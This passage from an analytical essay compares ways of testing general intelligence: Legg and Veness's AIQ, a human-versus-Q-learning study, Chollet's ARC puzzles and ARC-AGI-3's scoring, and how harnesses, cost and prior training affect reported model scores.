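Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula with their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The examiner draws programs at random, bit by bit, which produces short and long ones about as often as the formula requires. The examiner can then average the results without calculating any weights.

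They wrote the environments in BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands for moving along a tape, changing or copying its symbols, and repeating steps. They added a ninth that writes a random symbol. The procedure is:

1. Draw commands at random until the end-of-program symbol comes up. Delete commands that cancel each other out, and reject programs that don't both read and write.
2. Put the agent's recent actions on the input tape and run the program.
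3. Treat the first symbol it writes as the reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and the next as the observation.
4. Give both to the agent, collect its next action, and repeat for a fixed number of cycles. Discard the program if it needs more than 1,000 steps in any cycle.
5. Run the same program again with every reward reversed in sign, so that random behaviour averages zero.
6. Repeat with thousands of programs and average the rewards.

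Legg and Veness tested six agents. In trials of 100,000 cycles, they ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

- Random, which scored zero
- Freq, which learns the average reward for each action but ignores observations
- Q(0), which learns a separate value for each action after each observation
- Q(λ), which also gives credit to earlier actions that led up to a reward
- HLQ(λ), which works similarly but adjusts its own learning rate
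- MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI

This is the order they expected. In shorter trials the other agents kept their order but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more elaborate model of the world takes longer to learn. The examiner therefore has to choose between favoring quick and slow learners when setting the length of the trial, as Legg and Hutter did when they capped rewards.

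The results changed little when Legg and Veness used more tape symbols or swapped the order of reward and observation. They had tried only one reference machine, though they were encouraged that the first one worked. Ranking six well-understood programs in the expected order is also a fairly easy test. The environments seem a weaker point, because environment programs with fewer than five commands did nothing very interesting, and many with thirty seemed incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness. It is therefore unclear how a person would score.

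### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and a program a simplified version of the anytime test. The environment was a set of three to nine cells, which people saw as coloured squares. Two characters, Good and Evil, started in randomly chosen cells and repeated the same fixed sequence of moves. Good left rewards behind and Evil left penalties. The subject also moved around and had to work out which character was which and where Good would go next. The researchers used neutral symbols for the characters to avoid giving people hints.

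Twenty university staff and doctoral students each played seven environments, with 20 moves in the smallest and 80 in the largest. The program used Q-learning, the method behind Legg and Veness's Q(0). Its average reward was 0.259 and the people's was 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did worse in more complex environments, with correlations of −0.44 for the program and −0.26 for the people.

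Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test wasn't general enough. They had helped the program by choosing the best of 400 combinations of its two settings, after trying each one in 1,000 practice sessions. The people had no such preparation, but unlike the program, they could carry over what they learned from one environment to the next. A longer test might have separated people from the program, but people found some of the more complex patterns very difficult, so they might not have come out ahead.

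The researchers suspect that the choice of environments was the main fault. Nearly all the weight went to simple patterns, and Good and Evil never reacted to the subject. Subjects had no chance to build up knowledge over time or to deal with another thinking creature. Legg and Veness give a similar explanation, that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

A strict defender of universal intelligence could accept the scores instead. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would do better than machine learning algorithms on their measure, and perhaps they don't. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues rejected the test because its result clashed with what they already believed about people and Q-learning. That is a reasonable way to judge a test, but it means researchers are still using ordinary judgments of intelligence to decide which environments count. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues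 recommend giving more weight to environments that reward social skills and accumulated knowledge, much as Goertzel's pragmatic measure allows.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet took a different route in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task shows little by itself, because a developer can buy any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills across a range of tasks, given the agent's prior knowledge and experience. Leaving out some weights, an agent's credit for learning a task is

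generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

where generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the agent's experience prepared it for.

Suppose two people become equally good at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand. If neither had played cards before, Chollet's measure gives the quicker one far more credit. If the quicker one had spent years playing an almost identical game, the slower one could get more credit. Goertzel's efficient measure also divides success by the resources used, but he counts computing resources, whereas Chollet counts information.

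Chollet's full formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. A practical test has to keep prior knowledge roughly equal and count experience. His first attempt was a set of static puzzles called ARC, now ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The solver needs only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI systems scored below 20% on these puzzles until 2024.

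Static puzzles don't measure how much experience an agent needs, because the examiner supplies all the examples, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, changed the format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents the new version, ARC-AGI-3, as a direct comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to learn what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones are harder puzzles that combine what the player learned earlier.

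*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts every action, whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan, and compares the total with a human baseline:

score for a level = (human actions / player's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

If the baseline is 30 actions, a player who takes 60 gets 25% for the level and one who takes 300 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game can't exceed 100%.

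According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public supplied the baseline, which is the median number of actions among those who completed a level. People can solve every environment, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score on the public games at about 48%.

The best AI model at the launch in March 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% after ARC Prize rescored it in April. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

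The leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that even machines that finished the games would need many more actions than people. In one run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand, recording the lengths of moving parts, the positions of controls and the order of planned moves. These notes are patterns in Goertzel's sense because they describe how the game behaves in far less space than a record of every screen.

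### Where does the agent end?

Astra's two September scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each screen to the model, sends back its actions, and controls how much of its own history the model can see. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. The results also depend on how much reasoning the examiner allows:

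| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures therefore differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, but the gap is about as large at equal effort. The technology news site TNW notes in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did much better with reasoning switched off in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW also corrects its earlier coverage, which compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol had used the standard harness.

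OpenAI had complained about the harness in July. The official version at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra show a similar effect.

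The standard harness is a little like a chess game in which a new player takes over after every move with only a written note from the last one. Although the players are equally strong, they will probably play worse as a team than any one of them would alone.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent π is whatever turns the whole record of observations, rewards and actions into the next action. A harness that hides part of the record or erases the model's reasoning changes π, even when the model is the same. The two scores therefore belong to two different agents, and a model's score means little without a description of the harness.

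Which agent to test depends on the purpose. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general intelligence should be able to cope with them. But those conditions can put a model at a disadvantage if its developers trained it to rely on its earlier reasoning. The adapter is closer to how people would use the model and to how the human testers played, since they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

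Examiners can extend the agent further by giving it tools. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving guards. The small language model that won an ARC Prize (2026) award for open-source entries plays by writing Python programs, so ordinary software does some of its work. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so a fair comparison would need people with the same tools.

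The score also leaves out cost. Astra's run at 62.7% cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game if it played each of the 55 games in the set once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each one completed. That difference would count heavily against Astra under Goertzel's efficient measure.

### Practising for the unfamiliar

An environment that surprises one agent may be predictable to another that knows more patterns. A developer who studies a published family of games can teach a model their common patterns, such as the usual kinds of lock, key and moving platform. A new game from the same family would then be more predictable to the model.

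ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this kind of preparation. The action count starts at zero when a game begins, so a model that has practised on thousands of similar games can score higher than one that hasn't. Chollet's formula would count that knowledge against the practised model, but an examiner would need to know what the model was trained on to apply it. We can't tell from Astra's score alone how much of its success came from handling new situations and how much from experience with similar ones.

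ARC Prize protects its test mainly by keeping most of the games secret. *Schema* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for tests that the organisers run, and 55 private ones for competitions. Secrecy stops developers from training on the exact games, though a company whose model runs on its own servers could in principle record the semi-private ones during a test. Secrecy also limits outside checks. *Schema* tests its own system only on the public games, because the hidden sets aren't available for general academic use.

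Hernández-Orallo and Dowe generate new environments for each test, as do Legg and Veness, so agents can't memorise them and nothing has to be kept secret. A developer can still adapt an agent to the whole family of environments. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tuned their Q-learning program on random environments much like those in the test, and Legg and Veness searched for the best settings for their agents. Such tuning is less useful with a wider family because its environments have less in common.

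Legg and Hutter suggested letting agents train on sample environments before the test. If every agent gets the same practice, none gains an advantage by practising secretly on the same material. But the score then reflects what agents can do after preparation, so it is a weaker measure of how they handle something new.

Another check is to keep a game's logic but change how it looks. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, although a preview version of the model had scored only 0.37% in ARC Prize's launch results. The comparison is rough, because the text versions couldn't reproduce all the spatial logic and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. Still, it suggests that some of the early failures came from trouble reading the grids, much as the Zambian children's difficulty with sorting came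 partly from the photographs.

The most common remedy is to replace the test. ARC Prize has done so twice, and it is considering how the next version could evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. New versions keep the problems unfamiliar for a while, but scores on different versions can't be compared directly. This approach also depends on designers continuing to find tasks that people can do and machines can't.

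### Which parts of Goertzel's definition do the tests sample?

Goertzel's definition requires an agent to succeed at difficult goals, in a range of environments that are unpredictable in detail but have patterns it can learn. The tests cover these requirements unevenly:

| Test | What is there to learn? | Do actions affect what comes next? | Is it unpredictable in detail? | How wide is the range? |
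|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-test | The rule behind a series | No | No | Letter series only |
| Anytime test | Whatever the generated environments contain | Yes | Possibly, but the test doesn't select for it | Very wide in principle |
| AIQ | Whatever regularities the random programs contain | In many programs | In some programs, through random symbols | Random programs, mostly short |
| Good and Evil | One repeating sequence, and which character is which | Only the subject's position and rewards | No | Small sets of cells with one goal |
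| ARC-AGI-3 | Rules, controls and goals | Yes | No, once the player knows the rules | Dozens of games with different goals |

ARC-AGI-3 covers more of the definition than any other test that a person or a current AI system can take. It also partly answers Weinbaum and Veitas's complaint about ready-made goals, because the player has to discover the goal, though the designer has already set it.

Its main omission is unpredictability in detail. ARC Prize says the games are deterministic and closed-ended, so a player who has learned the rules can often plan many moves ahead with confidence. The uncertainty is about the rules, which Goertzel's four sensitivity measures take as given. So the games test how well a player discovers rules, but hardly test how well it acts when knowing the rules isn't enough to predict what will happen.

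The AIQ environments can include chance, but nothing ensures that a useful pattern remains despite it. A test designer could calculate Goertzel's sensitivities for each program and keep only the environments that meet his condition.

However, chance would make such a test slow. In the animal's valley, telling apart two foragers that succeed 80% and 77% of the time would take about 1,500 days of observing each, whereas in a game without chance, a single extra move is a real difference.
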